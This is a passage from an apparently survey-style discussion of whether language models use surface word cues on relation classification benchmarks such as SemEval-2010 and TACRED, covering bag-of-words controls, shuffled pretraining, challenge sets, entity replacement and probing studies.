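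The models could have learned about word order in the second stage, when they saw normal sentences, so this result doesn't show that the tasks can be solved without it. Sinha and colleagues also trained a true bag-of-words version of RoBERTa, without position embeddings (the vectors that encode each word's position), and it did far worse. The table includes PAWS, a test in which swapping a few words often changes whether two sentences mean the same thing.

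| Version of RoBERTa | Does one sentence follow from another? | PAWS | Which word came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pretraining | 86.1 | 94.5 | 80.4 |
| Shuffled pretraining | 82.6 | 89.7 | 71.8 |
| No position embeddings | 63.4 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Random weights | 65.7 | 56.6 | – |

The last column comes from Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They froze Sinha and colleagues' models, gave a simple classifier the vectors of two words from a normal sentence, and trained it to predict which word came first. The classifier did much better than chance, even with vectors from the model trained on shuffled text.

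That model had picked up some order because the shuffling was imperfect. Sinha and colleagues moved whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the two pieces of "pineapples" stayed together in order. The model could learn from such cases that neighbouring positions matter. In short sentences, some words also landed next to their original neighbours by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the pieces themselves, a faint signal remained, because short and long sentences tend to use different words.

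They also found tasks where order matters more. Shuffled pretraining lowered the average score on a group of harder tests by 8.1 points, and removing position embeddings lowered it by 19.8. In one example, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader needs to know who did the explaining to know who "he" is, and a bag of words doesn't contain that information. Two of the tests with the largest drops had been filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from superficial cues. The SemEval organisers did not filter their sentences in this way.

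Pretraining on text with shuffled word order may do little harm to a model's factual knowledge. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested models on relations such as which administrative region a place is in. On the Danish part of the test, RoBERTa scored 12.2 after normal pretraining and 13.3 after shuffled pretraining, but 6.9 without position embeddings. However, the test covers facts about the world, and a model might name a town's region correctly without being able to identify whether a particular sentence states it.

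Shuffling the SemEval sentences would test that second ability more directly. The direction of each label depends on which noun comes first, so the two nouns should stay in place while the other words move. The burst sentence might become "By burst water the been hammer has caused pressure". Researchers could train one probe on ELMo's vectors for the normal sentences and another on its vectors for the shuffled ones. The difference in score would estimate how much word order contributes, without comparing ELMo with a much simpler classifier.

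Swapping the two nouns, which Pham and colleagues also tried on GLUE, would be less useful here. The burst sentence, for example, keeps its label when its nouns are swapped, so a model's prediction should not change either.

Shuffling the input may also make ELMo's vectors worse simply because ELMo was trained on normal text, which would make word order look more important than it is. A model pretrained on shuffled text would avoid this problem, and freezing it would prevent it from learning about order from the SemEval sentences. Ravishankar and colleagues' results suggest also using the version without position embeddings, since it was their only full-size model whose vectors revealed almost nothing about order.

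## Whether trained relation models depend on surface cues

The bag-of-words control shows that a cue is enough to predict many of a dataset's labels, but not that a given model uses it. To test whether a model does, researchers have to change the sentences or the dataset.

Deleting a key word isn't enough to show that a model depends on surface cues, because without "caused", even a careful reader of the burst sentence loses the reason for answering Cause-Effect. It is more informative to keep the word and remove the relation, as in the sentence about the storm, the leak and the fire when "storm" and "fire" are the spans. A model that answers Cause-Effect there has probably relied on the word regardless of what it connects.

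### The right words with the wrong pair

Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, built a test of this kind from real sentences, for models trained on TACRED. They suspected that these models follow a simple rule, which accepts a relation r between two names e₁ and e₂ in a sentence s if

s mentions r, and the types of e₁ and e₂ suit r

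An example sentence from Rosenman and colleagues says that Edward was born in York in 1561 and names his parents, John and Mary. The sentence mentions a birth, and a person and a year are suitable types for a date of birth. A rule that checks only these two things gives 1561 as the birth date whether the marked person is Edward, John or Mary. Rosenman and colleagues show a model making the same three predictions.

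Entity types alone sometimes mislead a model. Only one TACRED relation connects a person with a religion. A RoBERTa classifier predicted this relation in 8,156 of 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that named both, and 42 of the 100 predictions that the researchers checked were wrong.

TACRED does little to make a model learn more than the rule. Only 3.46% of its sentences have marked pairs with different labels, and its creators chose pairs in a way that favoured related ones. So if a sentence mentions a birth date, the marked person is usually the one born then. SemEval sentences have only one marked pair each, which probably has the same effect. Rosenman and colleagues expect this effect in any dataset collected in a similar way.

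To find difficult sentences, the researchers ran a classifier based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, on more than ten million Wikipedia sentences. They kept sentences in which it assigned the same relation to two entity pairs whose types fit that relation, because at least one of those labels was probably wrong. They sampled 100 sentences for each of 30 relations, and two of the researchers labelled the pairs by hand. The set has 3,000 sentences and 10,844 pairs, and 44% of the pairs have the relation.

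The table shows how often each model accepted true and false pairs. The last column is the difference between these two rates, in percentage points.

| Model | TACRED F1 | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 70.8 | 89.7% | 57.5% | 32.2 |
| BERT | 67.5 | 70.0% | 35.2% | 34.8 |
| KnowBERT | 71.5 | 84.2% | 37.1% | 47.1 |
| RoBERTa | 71.3 | 82.9% | 34.7% | 48.2 |
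| SpanBERT, question answering | 59.1 | 71.5% | 21.3% | 50.2 |
| BERT, question answering | 52.0 | 62.9% | 29.1% | 33.8 |
| ALBERT, question answering | 61.4 | 71.5% | 21.2% | 50.3 |

A model that followed the rule exactly would accept nearly every pair, true or false. SpanBERT comes closest, but it was also used to select the sentences, so some of its errors result from the selection. The other three relation classifiers were not used to select sentences and still accepted more than a third of the false pairs. They accepted true pairs much more often, however, so the choice of pair does affect their answers. The sentences were chosen for being difficult, so these error rates would be lower on ordinary text.

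The last three models were trained to answer questions about a text rather than to classify relations. For each pair, Rosenman and colleagues asked two questions, such as who founded a company and what a person founded, and accepted the relation if the model answered either one with the right name. They conclude that these models are better at linking an event to the people and things involved in it. The evidence is mixed, because the question-answering models reject more true pairs as well as more false ones. BERT separates true from false pairs about equally well in both forms (33.8 and 34.8 points). SpanBERT improves by 18 points, but only relative to the classifier that was used to select the sentences.

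Rosenman and colleagues then added half of the new pairs to TACRED's training data and tested the relation classifiers on the other half. The share of false pairs accepted fell from 58% to 17% for SpanBERT and from 32% to 17% for RoBERTa. Both still accepted more than 80% of the true pairs, and their scores on the original TACRED test changed by less than half a point.

The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a SpanBERT model that accepts most of these false pairs from one that rejects most. The experiment also shows that the model could learn to check the pair once its training data required it, with added pairs amounting to only 8% of the original training set. Some of the improvement may be specific to this test, since both halves came from the same search.

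### Replacing the names

Peng and colleagues had already found that BERT can often predict a TACRED label from the names alone. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still give the right answer when only the names in a sentence change (*How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*). They replaced the names of people and organisations in the TACRED test set with random names of the same type, drawn from 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations on Wikipedia.

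One test sentence is about a man accused of shooting a woman named Aquash and leaving her to die on a reservation in South Dakota. LUKE, a language model that represents entities as well as words, correctly identified South Dakota as the state where she died. When "Liu Shaozhuo" replaced "Aquash", LUKE found no relation, although the sentence describes the death just as clearly.

Over the whole test, LUKE's F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0. IRE, another strong relation classifier, fell from 74.6 to 49.3. These drops are close to a worst case, because Wang and colleagues kept trying new names in each item the model still got right, up to 200 times.

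Even rare errors add up over this many attempts. Suppose each new name has a 0.2% chance of causing an error, independently of the others. The probability that an answer is still correct after 200 replacements is 0.998²⁰⁰, or 67%. A model that is right 99.8% of the time with a random name would lose a third of its correct answers, not far from LUKE's 38% drop in F1. LUKE's drop shows that misleading names exist for many sentences, but not how often it would fail on an unfamiliar name.

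*A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller drops on a test based on the same approach. On TACRED, the large version of LUKE fell from 71.1 to 63.8 and RoBERTa from 70.8 to 61.5. On a financial dataset, the drops were only 1.6 and 2.4 points. Fewer repeated attempts could explain the difference on TACRED, but a loss of seven to nine points is still substantial.

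Some replacements remove legitimate evidence along with the surface cue. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a sentence introduces Kercher's mother, Arline Kercher. Replacing both names removes the shared surname, which a human reader might also use, but the word "mother" remains and should be enough to identify the relation.

A correction method called CoRE provides better evidence that LUKE neglected the context. It hides the rest of the sentence to estimate what the model would predict from the names alone, then uses this estimate to correct the full prediction. With CoRE, LUKE scored 74.6 on the original test and 61.7 after the replacements, a drop of 13 points instead of 28. The context must therefore have contained enough information to correct many of the uncorrected model's errors.

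A model can also be robust to new names without being good at the task. When LUKE received only the types of the names, it scored 44.9 before the replacements and 45.9 after.

Random replacement wouldn't work on the SemEval data, where the spans are common nouns. Replacing "bottle" with "theory" would change the relation or make the sentence meaningless. The substitute has to be close in meaning, such as "jar" for "bottle". If a model then changed its answer, it would probably have learned something about the particular word instead of the kind of thing it refers to.

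### Moving a model to another dataset

Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*, trained two models on biographical sentences from one dataset and tested them on biographical sentences from another. The models were DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, and LLaMA 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model with eight billion parameters.

Two of the datasets were TACRED-RE, the corrected version of TACRED, and NYT, a set of newspaper sentences. A program labelled the NYT sentences by matching them with facts in the Freebase database. Six relations, including place of birth, appear in both datasets once the finer TACRED-RE labels are merged. The scores are macro F1.

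| Model | Trained on | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | NYT | 81 | 26 |
| DeBERTa | TACRED-RE | 72 | 53 |
| LLaMA | NYT | 87 | 45 |
| LLaMA | TACRED-RE | 82 | 62 |

Each row compares scores on two different tests, one of which may be harder. A fairer comparison uses the same test and varies the training data. On the TACRED-RE test, DeBERTa scores 72 after training on TACRED-RE and 26 after training on NYT, a loss of 46 points. On the NYT test, it loses 28 points when trained on TACRED-RE instead of NYT. LLaMA loses 37 points on the TACRED-RE test and 25 on the NYT test. The models therefore transfer badly, and those trained on NYT transfer worst.

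LLaMA's score on TACRED-RE fell as it was given more NYT data. It scored 58 without any training on relations, averaged 52 with five NYT examples in its prompt, and scored 45 after tuning on NYT.

The model may have learned the dataset's errors as much as any cue. One NYT sentence reports that Henryk Tomaszewski died at his home in Warsaw, but it is labelled place of birth, presumably because the labelling program found Warsaw listed as his birthplace in the database. A model that interprets this sentence correctly is scored as wrong, and training on many such sentences teaches a model to ignore the text's meaning.

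Arzt and colleagues examined a sample of the errors and attributed many to the automatic labels. They also blamed unclear definitions of "no relation" and the limit of one labelled relation per example. A sentence can express two relations, and a model that predicts the unlabelled one is marked wrong.

Results on a third dataset, Biographical, which contains Wikipedia sentences and shares four relations with the other two, support this explanation. LLaMA scores 79 on it after tuning on Biographical, 69 after tuning on TACRED-RE and 30 after tuning on NYT. NYT shares more vocabulary with Biographical than TACRED-RE does, so shared vocabulary can't explain why tuning on TACRED-RE worked better. Label quality is a more plausible reason, although the experiment compares only two training sources and each tuned score comes from a single run.

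Transfer tests are therefore a poor way to detect reliance on key words. "Born" suggests a birthplace in all three datasets, so a model that relied only on this word might transfer quite well, while one that interpreted every sentence correctly could still transfer badly if the datasets defined their labels differently. To check whether the labels were responsible, annotators could relabel a few hundred test sentences using the training dataset's definitions and see whether the model's score recovered. Arzt and colleagues also recommend adding sentences that contain "born" or "died" without expressing the usual relation, which would directly test whether the model relies on these words.

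### Small tuned models and large general ones

In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tuned small language models on several relation benchmarks together and compared them with much larger general-purpose models. Across seven general-domain benchmarks, a tuned half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 83 F1, compared with 69 for GPT-5.4 and 66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both without examples. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests in April 2026.

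SemEval-2010 is one of the seven benchmarks. The scores below are micro F1 over the nine relations, including direction but excluding Other. The tuned Qwen and Llama models use the same number of examples in training and testing.

| Model | Trained on SemEval sentences | Examples in the prompt | SemEval F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | – | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Yes | 2 | 88.6 |
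| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Yes | 2 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Yes | 0 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Yes | 2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Yes | 0 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Yes | 0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 70.9 |

Christou and Tsoumakas attribute the advantage of a model with half a billion parameters over GPT-5.4 to training on the task. They don't claim that the model understands English sentences better than GPT-5.4, which would be an odd conclusion. The examples in the prompt can't explain the advantage, because Llama 3.2 beats GPT-5.4 by 15 points when neither is given any.

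On the official SemEval measure, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score about 70, while an older bag-of-words support vector machine trained by Hashimoto and colleagues scored 76.5. That classifier had little or no information about word order, but it was trained on 8,000 labelled sentences. Familiarity with the benchmark's own sentences and labels evidently improves scores, and a classifier can gain much of that familiarity without understanding sentences at all.

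CoNLL04, another of the seven benchmarks, is an extreme case because its five relations correspond exactly to the types of the two marked names. A lookup table can therefore score 100 from the types alone. The best small models score 99.5 and GPT-5.4 scores 92.6, although the prompts gave the types to both. This regularity is enough to produce the entire gap. SemEval has no rule this reliable, but its repeated search phrases provide many weaker ones.

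Training also teaches a model the conventions behind the labels. For example, the SemEval annotators chose Cause-Effect over Entity-Origin for "radiation from the sun". A model trained on similar sentences can learn which label the annotators preferred, while GPT-5.4 has to guess unless its training data included the benchmark. Cues and conventions are hard to separate in practice. A model that learns to answer Cause-Effect when "radiation" comes before "from" has learned both a surface cue and the annotators' convention.

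The prompt for the general-purpose models listed the 19 labels but did not define the relations or explain how the labels encode direction. The models had to output only a label, and a 64-token limit left almost no room for reasoning. Only exact matches counted, so an answer with the right relation but the wrong direction got no credit.

The tuned models' scores depended heavily on knowing which labels to use. On average, the models scored 5.7 points higher on SemEval when the prompt left out the list of labels, so they no longer needed it. The larger Qwen2.5 scored 0.7 without examples because it answered with labels from other datasets, while the version tuned and tested with two examples scored 88.6. Two examples can hardly teach a model nine relations, so they probably helped mainly by showing which set of labels to use.

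A fuller prompt would probably help GPT-5.4, but it might not close the gap. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared several ways to find relations between methods, datasets and other items in scientific papers. One approach gave a large general-purpose model similar examples with step-by-step reasoning, but a tuned T5 language model did best, with a macro F1 of 74 on abstracts and 70 on full papers. That task has its own labels and conventions, so the result is only indirect evidence about SemEval.

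Researchers could test the same general-purpose model on SemEval with and without the relation definitions. *R1-RE* (2025) uses the material needed for this comparison, 500 SemEval test sentences and an annotation guide that defines each relation. The size of any improvement with the guide would show how much of the gap came from missing definitions.

An easier check is to rescore the general-purpose models' answers without counting direction. This requires no new model runs, because Christou and Tsoumakas published the answers they collected. If GPT-5.4's score rose from 71 to well above 80, the way the labels encode direction would be a large part of the problem. Frequent confusion between Entity-Origin and Cause-Effect would instead suggest a problem with the definitions.

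### Testing key words on SemEval sentences

Scores for individual relations give a first indication of what tuned models use. *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026) reports them for a dataset with the same relation names as SemEval. On the English sentences, a tuned XLM-R-large scored 95 on Cause-Effect and 86 on Instrument-Agency, and a tuned Gemma scored 92 and 86. The winner of the 2010 SemEval competition had scored 89.6 and 68.5.

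If the test sentences are comparable, scores improved most on the relation with the fewest telltale words. This suggests that the newer models encode more information about what the nouns refer to, or make better use of the words around them. But a model could still score 95 on Cause-Effect by relying heavily on "caused", because most of the sentences can be classified that way.

A more direct test would alter the sentences in several ways and compare the answers. The examples here are invented:

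| Text | Spans | Correct label | Likely answer from "caused" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak caused a fire | leak, fire | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) |
| The storm had passed when the leak caused a fire | storm, fire | Other | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) |
| the fire that the smoke caused | fire, smoke | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) |
| The leak touched off a fire | leak, fire | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) | No cue |

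The first sentence checks that the model can handle the easy case. The second tests whether it connects "caused" to the right nouns, and the third tests whether it uses the grammar to find the direction. The fourth is harder to interpret, since a model may fail it simply because it doesn't know the expression "touched off".

Researchers would need many such sets, with varied wording, and should report results for each kind of sentence separately, because a single average could hide the problem. For example, a model that always answered Cause-Effect(e1,e2) would get two of these four sentences right.

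They should also run a bag-of-words classifier on the altered sentences. If "when" appeared only in sentences labelled Other, for instance, the classifier could learn this from a few training examples and pass the second test without connecting "caused" to anything. A high bag-of-words score would mean that the new sentences contained their own cue and needed rewriting.

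## What the result allows one to say about semantic understanding

Three claims are easy to confuse when a language model does well on the SemEval relation benchmark: that key words help a model score well, that the model's vectors carry information about relations, and that the model understands relations. The bag-of-words result bears differently on each.

### One result, three claims

The result most directly supports the claim about key words. A classifier with no information about word order recovered over 70% of ELMo's gain, so an unordered list of words is enough to achieve most of that gain on the benchmark. This finding is about the sentences and their labels, not about ELMo, and strictly speaking it covers all words, not only key words.

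The bag-of-words control does not affect the claim that ELMo's vectors carry information about relations, because the probe still does far better with the contextual vectors than without them. Even a weak signal of the word "caused" in a noun's vector counts as information about the relation. The control does weaken the stronger claim that the vectors encode who caused what, beyond which words are present. The experiment's only support for that claim is ELMo's remaining lead of at most 6.6 points, some of which may come from ELMo's larger vocabulary.

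Semantic understanding is hard to define, but a workable standard for this narrow task is that a model's answer should change when the relation changes, even if the words stay the same, and should not change when only the wording does. The control shows that ELMo's 22-point gain was weak evidence of meeting this standard, but it doesn't show that ELMo fails it.

As an illustration with invented probabilities, suppose a model that understood relations would have a 95% chance of gaining at least 15 points on this benchmark. Before the control, one might have given a model that only tracks words a 10% chance of doing as well, so a gain that large would have favoured understanding by 9.5 to 1. The control shows that words alone can produce a gain of at least 15.5 points. If that raises the 10% to 90%, the same gain favours understanding by only 1.06 to 1, which is almost no evidence either way.

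### How later work used the finding

Tenney and colleagues needed the control because relation classification didn't fit their main conclusion, that contextual models "encode syntax more so than higher-level semantics". ELMo's largest gain was on relation classification, a task meant to require semantic reasoning. At most 6.6 points of that gain remain after subtracting what the bag of words recovers. This remainder is between ELMo's gains of 4.7 points on the first dataset about participants' properties and 8.7 points on resolving references in ordinary text, so relation classification no longer looks like an exception.

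Evidence from outside this benchmark also supports their conclusion. Another of their tasks is to identify the role a phrase plays in an event. ELMo gained 19.0 points on core roles, such as who pushed and who was pushed, which are closely tied to grammar. It gained only 8.8 points on other roles, such as purpose and cause, even though the lexical baseline did about equally well on both kinds.

But the comparison between syntax and semantics is not quite fair. At labelling phrases, a syntactic task, a simple baseline that saw two neighbouring words on each side recovered all of ELMo's 15.4-point gain. Tenney and colleagues took this to mean that ELMo's information about phrases is mostly local, but they still counted it as syntactic. By the same reasoning, ELMo's vectors contain information about relations, even if most of it is about which words are in the sentence.

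In a follow-up, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used the same SemEval probe to find out where BERT's layers hold different kinds of information. They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured how much each layer added to the F1 score. On many tasks, the first seven of BERT-large's 24 layers added the most. They attributed these early gains to "heuristic shortcuts", since a probe can predict many labels from shallow statistics. But on relation classification, the improvement was spread over nearly all the layers. They left open whether BERT has trouble representing relations or whether semantic information is just harder to localize.

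The main text of the follow-up doesn't mention the bag-of-words control, although all three authors had worked on the earlier paper. The control could have helped answer the question they left open. If the early layers were enough for the sentences that a bag-of-words classifier gets right, and the later layers mainly helped with the rest, the gradual improvement would come from a mixture of easy key-word cases and harder ones.

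Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) then brought the finding to a much wider audience in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of over 150 studies of BERT. They write that BERT encodes information about relations, among other things, "since this information can be detected with probing classifiers". They cite the 2019 probing paper for this without mentioning the lexical baseline or the bag-of-words control. The sentence is correct as a claim about vectors, but it appears in a chapter called "What knowledge does BERT have?", where a reader could easily take it for a claim about understanding.

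Rogers and colleagues do give general warnings about probing, including one from the follow-up that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". They also describe a case where probing results and behaviour differ. A probe can identify types of names well from BERT's vectors, yet replacing the names in a test of reference changed 85% of a model's predictions.

Amnesic probing removes a particular kind of information from a model's vectors and measures how much worse the model then does. Here, one would remove the information that lets a probe detect the word "caused" in a sentence, then train the relation probe again. If its score on Cause-Effect sentences fell to the level of the lexical baseline, the vectors would have held little else that helps identify that relation.

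### Is "caused" a spurious cue?

Whether reliance on "caused" counts against a model depends on what makes a cue spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a test of language understanding no single word should carry any information about the label. For every word xᵢ and label y, they require

P(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

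Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually accompanies praise, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review from that word alone. The correlation is useful for sorting reviews but a problem for testing understanding, because a program can use it without combining the word with any others.

"Caused" clearly violates this condition. All nine sentences with the word in the Hugging Face sample are labelled Cause-Effect. If the ten labels, ignoring direction, were equally likely for a sentence with "caused", the probability of all nine having this label would be 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Gardner and colleagues correct for testing many words at once, which makes chance patterns more likely. Even across 20,000 words, the probability of such a pattern would be at most about one in 50,000, far below their threshold of one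 in 100.

They also show that trained models learn such correlations. They took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and gave it single words instead of sentences. The words most strongly tied to a label in the training data raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the most weakly tied words did.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a label can depend on some of the words that correlate with it and be invariant to others. Suppose reviewers who mention pizza usually like it, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. Other reviewers may well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a group that uses "amazing" as criticism.

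The SemEval sentences contain both words that affect the relation and words that only correlate with it. In two Entity-Destination sentences in the sample, someone puts "a million into" something. Changing "million" to "thousand" wouldn't affect the relation, so a classifier that relies on "million" has learned an artifact of the search used to collect the sentences. Changing "caused" to "prevented" in the burst sentence removes the relation. On this view, only the link between "million" and the label is spurious.

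Eisenstein also shows how hard it would be to meet the strict condition. In his small model of restaurant reviews, writers would have to like every dish equally often and phrase half of all praise and half of all complaints with a negation, such as "wasn't disappointing". A richer grammar adds more such conditions. Even in a perfectly balanced dataset, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would still reverse a review's sentiment, so a word can be essential to every sentence it appears in even if it is uninformative on average. He concludes that someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are a problem, because word frequencies alone can't determine this.

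Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) go further in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* and argue that default meanings are part of understanding. Most text leaves much unsaid, so readers have to assume that people like receiving gifts or that "the president" means the current one, unless something suggests otherwise. A model could not learn these defaults from a dataset with all such regularities removed.

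They also show that balancing single words doesn't stop a model from learning shortcuts. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs. It will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike? (2022)* describes a class of cues that fits "caused" better than either extreme. The label depends on these features, so a model can't be expected to ignore them, but they don't determine the label by themselves. "Caused" is necessary in "The leak caused a fire", but it isn't sufficient in the sentence where the leak causes the fire and the marked nouns are "storm" and "fire". Gardner and colleagues concede something similar in a footnote. They found that a few word pairs in their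 data almost always go with one grammatical analysis, and they don't count these as artifacts because that is how English works.

Complete sentences do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides agree on the correct labels. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing (2021)* distinguishes two tests that both sides could accept. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as "million", and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should alter the label, such as replacing "caused" with "prevented". A model that passes both tests, and also labels the storm and the fire Other, is using "caused" much as a reader would.

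The sides do disagree about inputs that lack most of their context. Under the strict condition, a model given only the word "caused" should favour no label. Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument for defaults implies that it should lean towards Cause-Effect, as most English speakers would if they had to guess. The second answer seems better, and it makes the single-word experiment weak evidence of a fault in a model. Using "caused" as a cue is part of knowing English, but the strict position is still right that a benchmark tests little more than vocabulary if such cues are usually enough to choose the label.

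### Running the control on a current model

Researchers can apply the control to a model tuned on the SemEval data without access to the model's vectors. They fit a bag-of-words classifier to the 8,000 training sentences, holding some back to choose its settings. The classifier should receive the two nouns separately, in the order they appear, and the other words without any order. They then split the 2,717 test sentences by whether the classifier labels them correctly, and score the language model on each group.

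Suppose the classifier gets 2,065 sentences right, or 76%. Two invented language models with the same total could then look very different:

| | Bag correct (2,065 sentences) | Bag wrong (652 sentences) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 60% | 88% |
| Model B | 90% | 82% | 88% |

Model A does much better on sentences where key words are enough to identify the relation than on sentences where they aren't. Model B does almost as well on the second kind as on the first, which is better evidence that it uses something besides key words. But A may also be using grammar on the first kind, and B may just have a larger vocabulary than the bag-of-words classifier.

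The classifier gets some sentences right by luck, which can distort the division, so it is safer to train it on several random parts of the training data and count a sentence as solved only if most versions get it right. Wrong labels can also distort the division because they will collect in the group that the classifier gets wrong, but that group is small enough for two annotators to check by hand.

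The next step is to add pairs of phrases that have the same bag of words but opposite labels. The fire-and-smoke pair is not ideal for a current model, because fires usually cause smoke and the model could get one of the phrases right from that knowledge alone. Panic and shortages can each cause the other, which makes a fairer test. With "panic" as e1 and "shortage" as e2, the passive gives a further pair:

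| Phrase | Cause | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| the panic that caused the shortage | panic | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) |
| the panic that the shortage caused | shortage | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) |
| the panic that was caused by the shortage | shortage | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) |
| the panic that the shortage was caused by | panic | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) |

The first two phrases have the same bag, and so do the last two. A model that uses only whether "caused" comes between the nouns could label both active phrases correctly, but would then get both passive ones wrong. A model that uses only whether the verb is passive would get one phrase right in each pair. The direction depends on both features together, so researchers should count a pair as solved only when the model labels both phrases correctly.

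A model could still memorise these four patterns if it saw them in training, just as it could memorise "very good" and "not bad". The test therefore needs varied verbs and extra words between the parts, and researchers should keep it out of the training data.

For researchers who also want to add altered sentences to the training data, Gardner and colleagues recommend edits that change the label about half the time. In one set of yes-or-no questions where the edits came close to that rate, the edited versions had far fewer words tied to an answer than the originals. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the edits made no apparent difference to the number of words tied to a label, probably because they mostly swapped one telltale word for its opposite.

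### When the model has seen no training examples

The comparison changes if the language model was not trained on the benchmark. The bag-of-words classifier has learned the organisers' repeated phrases and labelling habits from 8,000 sentences, while the language model must rely on general English and any explanation in the prompt. The classifier may then outscore the language model, as Hashimoto and colleagues' support vector machine outscores GPT-5.4, so a share of headroom means very little.

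Correct answers from a model that was not fine-tuned on the benchmark are also better evidence of semantic understanding in one respect, because the model had no chance to learn that "million" goes with Entity-Destination unless the benchmark was in its pretraining data. That is possible, since the sentences have been public since 2010. The model may still rely on "caused", but it would have learned that cue from English in general.

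*Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* reports scores for Gemma 4 31B before and after tuning. With a one-line description of each relation in the prompt, the model scored a macro F1 of 65.5 on the English sentences. Adding five examples raised this only to 66.0, while tuning the model on the English training data and a Romanian translation of it raised it to 88.0. The paper concludes that Gemma could already extract relations before tuning, and that its problem was the output format and the benchmark's particular labels.

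That explanation is plausible but incomplete. If format had been the main problem, a few examples should have helped more than they did. And since tuning teaches cues and conventions together, the 22-point improvement can't show which of these Gemma lacked.

Dividing the sentences by whether the bag-of-words classifier gets them right would help explain Gemma's improvement. If tuning helped mainly on the sentences the classifier gets right, much of what Gemma learned could be word cues and conventions that a simple classifier also picks up. A similar improvement on the sentences the classifier gets wrong would need another explanation. Anyone could already divide GPT-5.4's answers the same way, since Christou and Tsoumakas published them.

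A fairer control for an untrained model is to give the same model the two nouns in their original order and the sentence's other words in alphabetical order, with the same instructions and list of labels. Neither version has been given a labelled sentence, and the drop from the normal score estimates how much word order contributes. The estimate is imperfect because a strong model can often reconstruct a sentence from its words, and will tend to produce the most plausible one. It would probably turn the words of "the fire that the smoke caused" into a phrase about a fire causing smoke.

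### Word counts against language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of other tasks show how much the choice of test sentences matters. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a request to an AI assistant needs outside information, whether it needs any processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything in the world. They also trained text-only classifiers on the same 1,600 requests. A prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right, so guessing would score 12.5%.

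| Method | Ordinary requests | Requests with misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| The same, plus short character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence vectors from a smaller model | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes on four language models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| The four models' own answers, with four examples | 54.4–69.5% | – |

On ordinary requests, the probes beat the classifier in the first row by 9 to 12 points. On requests with misleading wording, the lead grows to 20 to 24 points. For example, one request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests that the assistant must look up live data, but the number needed is already in the request. The probes' lead shows that the vectors contain information beyond surface cues. However, these cues still strongly affect the probes, whose scores also fall by more than 30 points on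 the misleading requests.

The last row gives a reason for caution when a word-count classifier beats a model that was not trained on the task. All four language models did worse than the word counts when prompted to state the categories, although probes on the same models did better. A model can therefore score low when prompted even if its vectors contain most of the relevant information. Choo and colleagues point out that the probes had labelled training data while the prompted models had only four examples, so other prompts might narrow the gap.

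In studies of harmful requests, the advantage of probes over text-only classifiers also depends on the test. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that Naive Bayes classifiers using single words or word pairs detected malicious inputs with 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%, which was competitive with probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes on safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random unsafe prompt a higher score than a random safe one. On prompts from other sources, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

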